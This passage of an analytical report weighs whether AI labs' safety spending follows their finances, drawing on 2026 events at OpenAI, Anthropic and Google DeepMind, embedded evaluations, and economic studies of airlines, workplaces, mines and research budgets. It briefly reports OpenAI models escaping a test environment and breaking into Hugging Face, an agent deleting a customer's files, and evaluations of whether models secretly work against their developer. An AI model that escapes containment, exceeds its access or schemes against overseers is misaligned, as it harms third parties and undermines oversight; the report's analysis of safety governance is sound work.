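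It is harder to tell whether OpenAI cut any safety team. Its disputed changes to the Preparedness team and its merger of safety with research would have saved little money unless people left, and OpenAI has not published headcounts from before and after these changes. The evidence therefore neither shows nor rules out a cut made for financial reasons.

OpenAI fired three safety researchers that autumn. Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* reports that the company accused them of breaking its rules on sensitive information. One of them, Tomek Korbak, said managers had objected to how he communicated with METR, an AI-testing nonprofit that OpenAI had brought in to investigate a security breach. Another, Mikita Balesni, believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

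Neither explanation for the firings involves saving wages, and the three people fired were only about 1.5 percent of OpenAI's roughly 200 safety staff. If Balesni is right, the firings are evidence about management's priorities. They may also have had a larger effect than the loss of three staff, since the researchers fear that colleagues will now be less willing to raise safety concerns.

### The July attack

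The breach that METR investigated happened in July 2026, the same month as OpenAI's first round of price cuts. While OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, they escaped from their closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. In early August, OpenAI received the worrying test results on Astra, a model that played no part in the attack.

OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release, according to Constantin. It used the time to strengthen its research systems and have testers attack them. On 18 August its largest planned training run was still on hold, and the company was using smaller runs to test its safeguards. It had also begun the extra monitoring of its riskiest work.

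A pause in training can cost more than employing a research team for a year. In February, OpenAI expected to spend about $65 billion on training models in 2027, or $2.5 billion every two weeks. At that rate, a two-week pause that left a tenth of the training chips idle would waste $250 million, compared with roughly $150 million a year for 200 safety staff. The pause in August 2026 probably cost less, because OpenAI was training on a smaller scale and could put idle chips to other uses.

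The attack and the Astra results explain well why OpenAI did this in August rather than in June, while nothing in its finances does. They also make the price cuts a poor test of whether financial pressure reduces safety spending. Cheaper models and nervous investors might have led OpenAI to spend less, but the attack gave it a strong reason to spend more at the same time, and nobody can observe what it would have done without the attack.

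Abundant capital did not prevent the attack. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) cites an August report that AI-related companies in California had attracted $366 billion of venture capital in 2026, about half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic. In the lawsuit the article covers, filed on 16 November, the state accuses OpenAI of knowingly testing dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, blames a culture that puts growth and fast development ahead of safety.

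A court has yet to decide whether he is right. If he is, OpenAI failed to protect a test environment in a year of record investment, which would be more evidence that money alone doesn't produce safety. OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot" and said it was "investing significantly more" in its ability to step in when models misbehave.

The August pause came three months before the lawsuit, so the lawsuit cannot have caused it. Managers may have acted because they were alarmed themselves, or because they expected lawsuits, regulation and angry customers. Both motives lead to the same spending at first, but they would lead to different spending later if public attention faded.

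Anthropic reacted differently at first. According to Constantin, the company said in August that it saw no need to slow down. Less than a month later, on 12 September, Amodei published an essay arguing that AI companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly. Anthropic's finances had not collapsed or suddenly improved in those weeks, so money probably doesn't explain the change.

Safety failures can also affect money. Fear of stricter regulation caused some of the autumn's fall in AI shares, and Altman gave safety concerns as the reason for postponing OpenAI's stock market listing. Even if capital and safety work moved together in late 2026, the change in capital did not necessarily come first.

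### Who pays for outside assessors

In the same essay, Amodei promised to let independent evaluators work inside Anthropic. Altman promised the same for OpenAI. These "embedded" evaluators would have about the same access as an employee, so they could follow a model through training and question the people who build it. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) adds that embedded evaluators could check whether a company keeps its safety commitments.

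Anthropic and the consulting company Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. Anthropic's share averages $200 million a year, enough to pay about 270 people $750,000 each. That is 0.3 percent of Anthropic's annual revenue at the third quarter's rate. If prices fell by 20 percent and use stayed the same, it would still be less than 0.4 percent, so such a cut would hardly make the investment unaffordable. However, an expectation to invest is less binding than a contract, and some of the money will build Accenture's capacity rather than pay for tests of Claude.

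Anthropic pays Accenture directly for now but thinks the money should eventually come from governments or a common pool, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. An evaluator that depends on a lab for its fees has a reason to avoid upsetting that lab. More than 100 AI researchers signed a letter asking that no lab own or govern its evaluators, do other significant business with them, or pay them according to what they find. Accenture helps companies adopt AI, so it could have trouble meeting the second condition if much of that work involves Anthropic's models.

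METR would use its own money to evaluate Anthropic. It says it accepts no money from AI companies or their executives, so a lab could not end METR's work by cutting the lab's own budget. Critics, including the former White House adviser David Sacks, still question METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. If some of METR's donors hold much of their wealth in AI shares, a fall in those shares could reduce its funding.

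OpenAI announced its own assessments on 16 November, the day California sued. The assessors it had chosen, METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, all study AI models for safety problems. The lawsuit probably didn't prompt the announcement, since Balesni says assessors were already negotiating with OpenAI over access in the week he left.

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi describes four assessments that differ a good deal. Apollo will send six people for four months to find out whether models could secretly work against OpenAI and whether anyone would notice. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Transluce has six weeks to judge the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire will study the insides of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers, so thezvi thinks its work looks a lot like an ordinary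 contract.

OpenAI will supply Apollo and Transluce with computing and tools. It is less clear who pays the assessors' wages, though METR says it takes no money from AI companies. The sums are probably small. Apollo had six people working for four months, which is two years of one person's work and would cost $1.5 million at $750,000 a year. OpenAI's operating costs in the third quarter were about that much every nine minutes.

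Limited access constrains these assessments. Granting access costs OpenAI little money but could expose its secrets or embarrass it. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that Apollo's team can speak only to staff whom OpenAI selects, and that OpenAI may withhold information for security or intellectual property reasons. The magazine's publisher has sued OpenAI, so it is not a neutral observer, but OpenAI itself acknowledges that METR's assessment is narrower than METR had proposed.

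Apollo has some protection. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential details from its reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can also tell readers how the removals affect its conclusions.

thezvi welcomes the assessments but says they fall well short of Altman's promise. The assessors cannot read the company's internal messages on Slack, and none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. A lab can thus spend more on outside evaluation and still decide how much the evaluators learn. Because more money would not remove those limits, they are better evidence about management's priorities than about its budget.

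### Whether the auditor deadline is binding

OpenAI says the assessments also support its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the accord with President Trump in September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight.

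On 3 December the companies met members of the government's AI task force. They agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 to monitor model safety, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They also committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and will aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by the same date.

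Outside assessments are still voluntary, because a company that misses the deadline breaks a promise but no new law. A company could also meet the deadline by hiring an auditor on a small contract with narrow access. The embedded assessments OpenAI has already arranged might count, or the government might expect something closer to a financial audit.

The task force has limited time to press the companies. CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews* reports that the White House established it in mid-October for 120 days. Unless extended, it will end in mid-February, about two weeks after the January deadline. Its leader, Jay Clayton, said the Federal Trade Commission or the Justice Department would act against wrongdoing by AI companies. A company that misled the public about its auditor might face such action, much as California is suing OpenAI under a law against unfair and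 fraudulent business practices.

A shared deadline may still protect safety spending better than one lab's promise, but it does not bind developers outside the accord, including the Chinese labs whose cheap models helped push prices down.

### What the episodes favour

The strongest evidence for the priorities claim is what happened after OpenAI's 2023 promise. The company refused its safety team's requests for chips even though investors were covering its large losses. In late 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic promised more outside scrutiny, although only OpenAI had trouble raising money, so incidents and outside pressure explain those promises better than funding does.

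Investor capital looks necessary for safety work but not sufficient. At OpenAI, investors had to pay for much of the pause and the monitoring, but their money had also been available before July.

The claim that safety budgets depend on revenue has not had a fair test, because neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has yet had a sustained fall in revenue. The price cuts of 2026 are also recent, so a lab that sets budgets once a year might not reduce its safety staff until 2027, and could then do so by leaving vacancies unfilled.

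Such quiet cuts are easy to miss because reporters write about broken promises, attacks and firings, not about a team that hires five people instead of ten. The known episodes therefore overrepresent dramatic decisions relative to routine budgeting. Most of them also come from a single company, and those from 2026 overlap within six months. With so few cases and at least four possible causes, more than one explanation fits almost everything that happened.

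| Episode | Money or prices | Safety work | What else changed | Explanation it favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's computing promise, July 2023 to May 2024 | Investors covered large losses | Team received far less than promised, then OpenAI dissolved it and reassigned about 25 people | Board fight; Sutskever lost influence | Management priorities |
| Growth of safety teams, 2022 to 2026 | Token prices fell, but revenue and investment rose | Google DeepMind's AGI safety team grew by more than a third in 2023 and again in 2024 | Models became more capable | None, since all predict growth |
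| OpenAI's price cuts and funding round, July to December 2026 | Much cheaper small models; investors harder to persuade; revenue still rising | Monitoring grew; effect on safety staff unknown | July attack; reorganisation; three firings | None clearly |
| OpenAI after the July 2026 attack | No sudden change that explains the timing | Two-week training pause and new monitoring | Astra's test results | Incidents, with fear of outside pressure possible |
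| Embedded assessments, September to December 2026 | Anthropic had ample capital; OpenAI had more trouble raising it | Anthropic expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years; OpenAI arranged four limited assessments | Public promises, White House accord, California lawsuit | Outside pressure, with priorities deciding how much access to give |

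## Safety spending and finances in other industries

OpenAI and Anthropic have not yet had a sustained fall in revenue, but airlines, factories and mines have had many, and economists have measured what happened to safety in those years. Most of these studies count accidents or injuries, because economists can rarely observe safety spending. Cohn and Wardlaw (2016) note in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* that companies generally don't track it, so AI labs are not unusual in leaving it out of their accounts. Studies of research budgets can use reported spending, but those figures don't separate safety research from other research.

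### Airlines

In *Profitability and Product Quality* (1990), Rose followed 35 large American passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986. She compared each year's accidents with the previous year's operating margin (operating profit as a share of revenue), so that the cost of an accident could not explain a low margin. She controlled for the number and length of flights, the airline's experience, foreign and Alaskan routes, and industry-wide changes in safety over time.

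A margin 7.6 percentage points higher, a typical difference in her data, was associated with about 7.4 percent fewer accidents. At the accident rate of the early 1980s, that means 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42. But the margin of error is wide, ranging from about 15 percent fewer accidents to slightly more.

The link between airlines' profits and safety became stronger and more precisely estimated when Rose compared each airline only with its own long-run average. The link therefore can't be explained by some airlines always having bad managers who both lose money and neglect maintenance, although a change of managers might still affect both profits and safety.

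Based on that comparison, the table shows the change associated with a margin one percentage point higher. Incidents are dangerous events that do not result in an accident.

| Size of airline | Accidents, 1957–86 | Reported incidents, 1981–86 |
|---|---|---|
| Small (15 airlines) | −2.8% | −4.2% |
| Medium (14 airlines) | −1.8% | −2.7% |
| Large (6 airlines) | −0.7% (could be zero) | +0.7% |

The differences between airline size groups in the accident column could be due to chance. The incident figures differ clearly between the groups, but they depend partly on how honestly airlines report incidents. Rose suggests that large airlines may find it easier to raise money, or that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) may supervise them too closely for them to cut much safety spending.

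Like large airlines, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have ready access to money, but no regulator inspects AI labs as closely as the FAA inspects airlines. If supervision explains the result for large airlines, that result gives little reason to expect the same of these labs. OpenAI is closer to the small airlines, whose average margin in the 1980s data was about minus 1 percent. But its operating margin in the third quarter of 2026 was minus 135 percent, and Rose's data can't show how a company behaves when its losses are that large.

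In a later study of 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007, Madsen, a researcher at Brigham Young University, found that airlines were safest when their finances were either much better or much worse than in the recent past. Each 10 percent gap between an airline's performance and its profit goal, in either direction, was associated with a 7 percent lower likelihood of an accident. On this account, the riskiest airlines are those close to their profit goal, where a small saving can decide whether managers meet it. Anthropic may be in that position, because it has been near break-even for most of 2026 and now has public shareholders to satisfy.

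### Injuries at work

Cohn and Wardlaw matched federal injury records from about 25,000 workplaces to the accounts of the 2,251 companies that owned them, for 2002 to 2009. When a company's ratio of debt to assets rose by 22 percentage points, injuries at its workplaces were 5.6 percent above average the next year, and injuries serious enough to keep someone off work were 6.5 percent above. Debt in the previous two years predicted injuries but later debt did not, which makes it less likely that injuries caused the debt.

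Cash was a weaker predictor. Companies with more cash had fewer injuries, but the link disappeared when the researchers compared each workplace only with itself. They therefore looked at three events that changed some companies' cash and not others':

- In 2004 a tax holiday let American companies bring foreign profits home at a rate of 5.25 percent instead of 35 percent.
- The credit crisis of 2007 and 2008 hurt companies that had a lot of debt falling due.
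- Rising oil prices in the 2000s gave oil producers more money for their other businesses.

Injuries moved in the opposite direction from cash flow. A typical change in cash flow altered the injury rate by 8.7 percent in the tax case, 11.9 percent in the credit crisis and 8.4 percent in the oil case. These figures are approximate because the researchers had to estimate how much each event changed cash flow.

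The tax case is the most convincing. Injury rates at the companies hit by the credit crisis were already moving differently from those at the comparison companies, and the oil case covers only 19 companies. But even the tax result became statistically unclear in one of two models when the researchers compared workplaces within the same industry. They also cite an earlier study that found fewer safety violations at companies with more debt, which they attribute to its small sample and to its not comparing each company with itself over time.

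Pressure from lenders may be part of the explanation. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) finds that injuries rise after a company breaks the terms of a loan, when its creditors gain power over it and push it to cut costs.

Of the three labs, Anthropic most resembles an indebted manufacturer, because its $895.4 billion of computing commitments are claims on future cash, as debt is. But it holds far more cash than it needs for the next year's payments, which weakens the comparison. The comparison is even weaker for harm, because a factory's injuries fall on its own workers, who can demand higher pay for dangerous jobs or leave. Cohn and Wardlaw estimate that each injury costs the company about $99,000, including these higher wages and lost production. A lab has no comparable expense when it neglects research on systems that don't exist yet.

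### When the product's price falls

Charles, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety*, directly tested the effect of metal prices on worker safety, using quarterly records from American metal mines between 1983 and 2015. World markets set the prices of the 16 metals in the study, and a single American mine is too small to influence them. A poorly run mine therefore can't have caused a price change that preceded its injuries.

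When a metal's price rose by 1 percent, injuries per full-time worker at the mines producing it rose by 0.15 percent. Violations of safety rules rose by 0.13 percent and total working hours by 0.33 percent. If price falls have a proportional and opposite effect, a 20 percent fall would reduce the injury rate by about 3 percent.

This looks like the opposite of Rose's result, but a higher price does more than bring in money:

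*change in accidents = harm from faster production + harm from less training − benefit of better equipment*

A high price makes each hour of production more valuable, so the mine works faster and spends less time on training. A high price also gives the mine money for safer equipment. In these mines, the pressure to produce affected safety more than the extra money did.

The researchers separated the effect of having more money from the effect of having more reason to produce by looking at companies that owned mines producing different metals. A higher gold price brings money to a company that owns both a gold mine and a copper mine, but doesn't make an hour of work in the copper mine more valuable. In such cases, injuries fell at the mine whose metal hadn't changed in price, so money did improve safety when it came without a reason to produce more.

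The same reasoning applies to a lab that is short of chips. When it uses a chip for safety research, it gives up the revenue it could have earned by using that chip to serve customers, and it gives up less when prices are lower. If the lab also has ample cash, a price cut might therefore help safety research slightly. Anthropic fits this description best, since it has plenty of money and more customers than it can serve.

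However, a mine produces less when the gold price falls, while a lab's customers usually use its models more when prices fall, which leaves more requests to check. Models, unlike gold, also become obsolete, and their price often falls because a rival has released a better or cheaper one. The lab then has a reason to hurry its next release, and has more to lose from tests that delay it.

Charles and colleagues also cite evidence of stock market pressure. Listed companies that barely met their earnings forecasts had higher injury rates than those that missed them or beat them comfortably. This resembles Madsen's result for airlines and is another reason to watch Anthropic now that it is listed.

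### Research budgets

Accident studies are more relevant to tests and safeguards than to long-term safety research, which is more like other companies' research. In *Financing innovation and growth*, Brown, Fazzari and Petersen (2009) studied US high-tech companies during the 1990s boom. They modelled each company's research spending using its past research, cash flow and money raised by selling new shares. Both sources of money had significant effects on research at young companies but not at mature ones. The effects at young companies were large enough for changes in the supply of finance to explain most of the decade's research boom.

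OpenAI resembles these young companies more than the other labs do, because it still covers most of its costs by selling shares. If it behaves as those companies did, a weak stock market could hurt its research even while sales grow. OpenAI is far bigger than the young companies of the 1990s, but size alone may not protect it. *The sensitivity of R&D investments to cash flows* (Cincera, Ravet and Veugelers, 2015) found a similar difference between younger and older companies among the world's largest research spenders, especially in Europe.

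Cash reserves make a company's research spending less sensitive to swings in its finances. In *Cash holdings and R&D smoothing*, Brown and Petersen (2011) found that the companies most likely to have trouble raising money relied heavily on their cash reserves to keep research steady. Cutting and restarting research is expensive because a company that dismisses its researchers loses their knowledge and must later hire and train replacements.

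That argument is strong for safety researchers, who are scarce. Suppose a researcher costs $750,000 a year, and replacing her later would cost $1.1 million in recruitment and lost work. Dismissing her saves money only if her post stays empty for more than about a year and a half. The argument is weaker for vacancies, since a lab that leaves a post unfilled doesn't lose an existing researcher.

Brown and Petersen found in *Which Investments Do Firms Protect?* that during the financial crisis, companies with research budgets typically cut spending on buildings and equipment far more than spending on research. These companies used cash to protect research but not buildings and equipment, and some let their equipment run down. This pattern was strongest among companies likely to have trouble raising money.

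Anthropic's large reserve makes it the natural comparison, but it would find this strategy hard to copy. The companies in the crisis could stop buying equipment, whereas Anthropic cannot cancel most of its computing contracts.

If a lab kept its total research budget steady but moved people from long-term safety research to work on its next model, none of these studies would count that as a cut.

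### What a link with cash flow proves

All of this research draws heavily on Fazzari, Hubbard and Petersen (1988), who argued that outside money is a poor substitute for a company's own money when investors can't judge its projects. If they were right, investment at such companies should rise and fall with cash flow. Economists call the size of that response investment-cash flow sensitivity, and many have used it as a measure of financing constraints.

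*Do Investment-Cash Flow Sensitivities Provide Useful Measures of Financing Constraints?* (Kaplan and Zingales, 1997) concluded that they do not. It re-examined the companies that the 1988 study had identified as unusually sensitive to cash flow. Among these, investment responded more strongly to cash flow at companies that seemed to have less trouble raising money than at those that seemed to have more.

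A company near bankruptcy may use an extra dollar to pay its debts, so its investment hardly changes. A healthy company with growing sales may invest much more, because those sales bring in cash and also show that expansion will be profitable.

Between the first and third quarters of 2026, Anthropic's revenue rose by $12.2 billion and its operating costs by $11.1 billion, or 91 cents for each extra dollar of revenue. But Anthropic also had over $130 billion in the bank, and its costs grew partly because it was serving more customers, so these figures don't show that it could spend only what its customers paid.

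Fazzari, Hubbard and Petersen defended their original method in *Investment-cash flow sensitivities are useful*. They argued that their critics' theoretical model didn't match the approach such studies take, and that the critics had misjudged which companies were constrained and by how much. Kaplan and Zingales replied in *Investment-Cash Flow Sensitivities are not Valid Measures of Financing Constraints* that these criticisms were either wrong or supported their own case.

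The objection is strongest against the 2009 study of the technology boom, because young companies gained both money and exciting prospects in the late 1990s. It is weaker against the finding that companies spend reserves to protect research, since good prospects don't explain why a company would draw down its cash in a bad year. The mining study largely avoids the objection by using price changes at another mine.

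### Subsidiaries of rich companies

Owen Lamont's *Cash Flow and Investment* (1997) used the 1986 fall in oil prices to avoid the same problem. Cheaper oil reduced oil companies' cash but gave them no direct reason to invest less in businesses unrelated to oil. They still cut investment in those businesses significantly, compared with the median for each industry. The cuts fell mainly on units that the rest of the company subsidised in 1985.

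Google DeepMind is comparable to a subsidiary funded by an oil company, since Alphabet's other businesses, such as advertising, pay for shared AI research. The comparison is imperfect because Alphabet regards AI as essential to its main business, while an oil company could neglect an unrelated subsidiary without harming its oil business.

Researchers also dispute whether the oil companies were short of money. Schnure (1997), in *Internal Capital Markets and Investment*, found that few of them behaved as if they were, and that most had plenty of cash. He concluded that the fall in oil revenue didn't significantly affect their other investment, which, if true, gives less reason to expect cuts at Google DeepMind. But if Lamont is right that it did, the companies' cash makes his result more worrying, because it suggests that a rich parent may cut a subsidiary's budget without having to.

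Shin and Stulz found evidence of some link between a company's businesses. Investment in a diversified company's smallest division moved with the cash flow of its other divisions, especially at companies with high debt or a low market value relative to their assets. Alphabet fits neither description well. They also found that each division's share of investment changed slowly and did not seem to favour divisions with better opportunities. If Alphabet budgets this way, a bad year for advertising would cut safety and other research by similar percentages.

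Two studies extend this from investment to safety. In Cohn and Wardlaw's oil case and in the sister mines studied by Charles and colleagues, workplaces became safer when another part of the company earned more. But a rich owner can still cut spending on safety. Cohn and Wardlaw cite the 2005 explosion that killed 15 workers at the Texas City refinery of BP, one of the world's largest oil companies. Federal investigators partly blamed a decision, made under pressure to cut costs, not to replace a worn valve.

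### Accidents too rare to count

Rose's data contain roughly 980 accidents in 726 airline-years, and her main estimate is still uncertain. Three AI labs observed for ten years would provide only 30 lab-years. If financial pressure raised each lab's yearly chance of a catastrophe from 1 percent to 1.5 percent, the expected total across the three labs would rise from 0.3 to 0.45, a difference too small to detect statistically.

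Managers at AI labs may also struggle to tell whether a safety cut was a mistake. An airline that cuts maintenance too far may see more incidents within a year or two and reverse the cut, but a lab could cut research on a rare danger for a decade without any sign that it had made a mistake. Minor failures, such as an agent deleting a customer's files, happen often enough to give some warning, but they may have different causes from a catastrophe.

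The cost of a catastrophe would also fall mostly on people outside the lab. If a company worth $1.5 trillion caused $15 trillion of damage, its shareholders could lose at most a tenth of that. Rose mentions a related theory that companies near bankruptcy may take more risks because they have little left to lose. Airlines and manufacturers bear more of the cost of ordinary accidents, yet the studies suggest that many of them still became less safe when money was short. In this respect, the comparison with those industries probably understates how readily a lab would cut work against catastrophic risks.

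### What the studies predict for each kind of lab

In the airline and workplace studies, a typical change in a company's finances altered accident or injury rates by roughly 5 to 12 percent. Safety budgets may have changed by different percentages, because a large spending cut might cause only a few more accidents at first, especially if existing equipment and trained staff still keep the company safe.

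A lab with large reserves should keep most of its safety researchers through a temporary fall in prices, because rehiring them would cost more than keeping them. Anthropic has such reserves after its public offering. If prices stayed low for years, it would have to save its cash for computing contracts, and the results for indebted companies would become more relevant. Until then, pressure to meet quarterly profit targets may be a bigger danger than a shortage of money.

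OpenAI should be the most exposed of the three because it must keep raising money. The studies of young companies suggest that its research would respond to investors' willingness to fund it as well as to its own revenue. Its cash would let it avoid sudden cuts for perhaps two or three years. If new money stopped coming, the research studies suggest that it would delay buying equipment, if its contracts allowed, before laying off researchers.

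A fall in the price of Gemini should matter much less to Google DeepMind than a fall in Alphabet's advertising profits. Even if those profits fell, deep cuts to the whole lab would be unlikely, because Alphabet has cash and needs better AI. The evidence on subsidised divisions suggests that work with no product of its own would be at greater risk, and long-term safety research fits that description better than work on the next Gemini model does.
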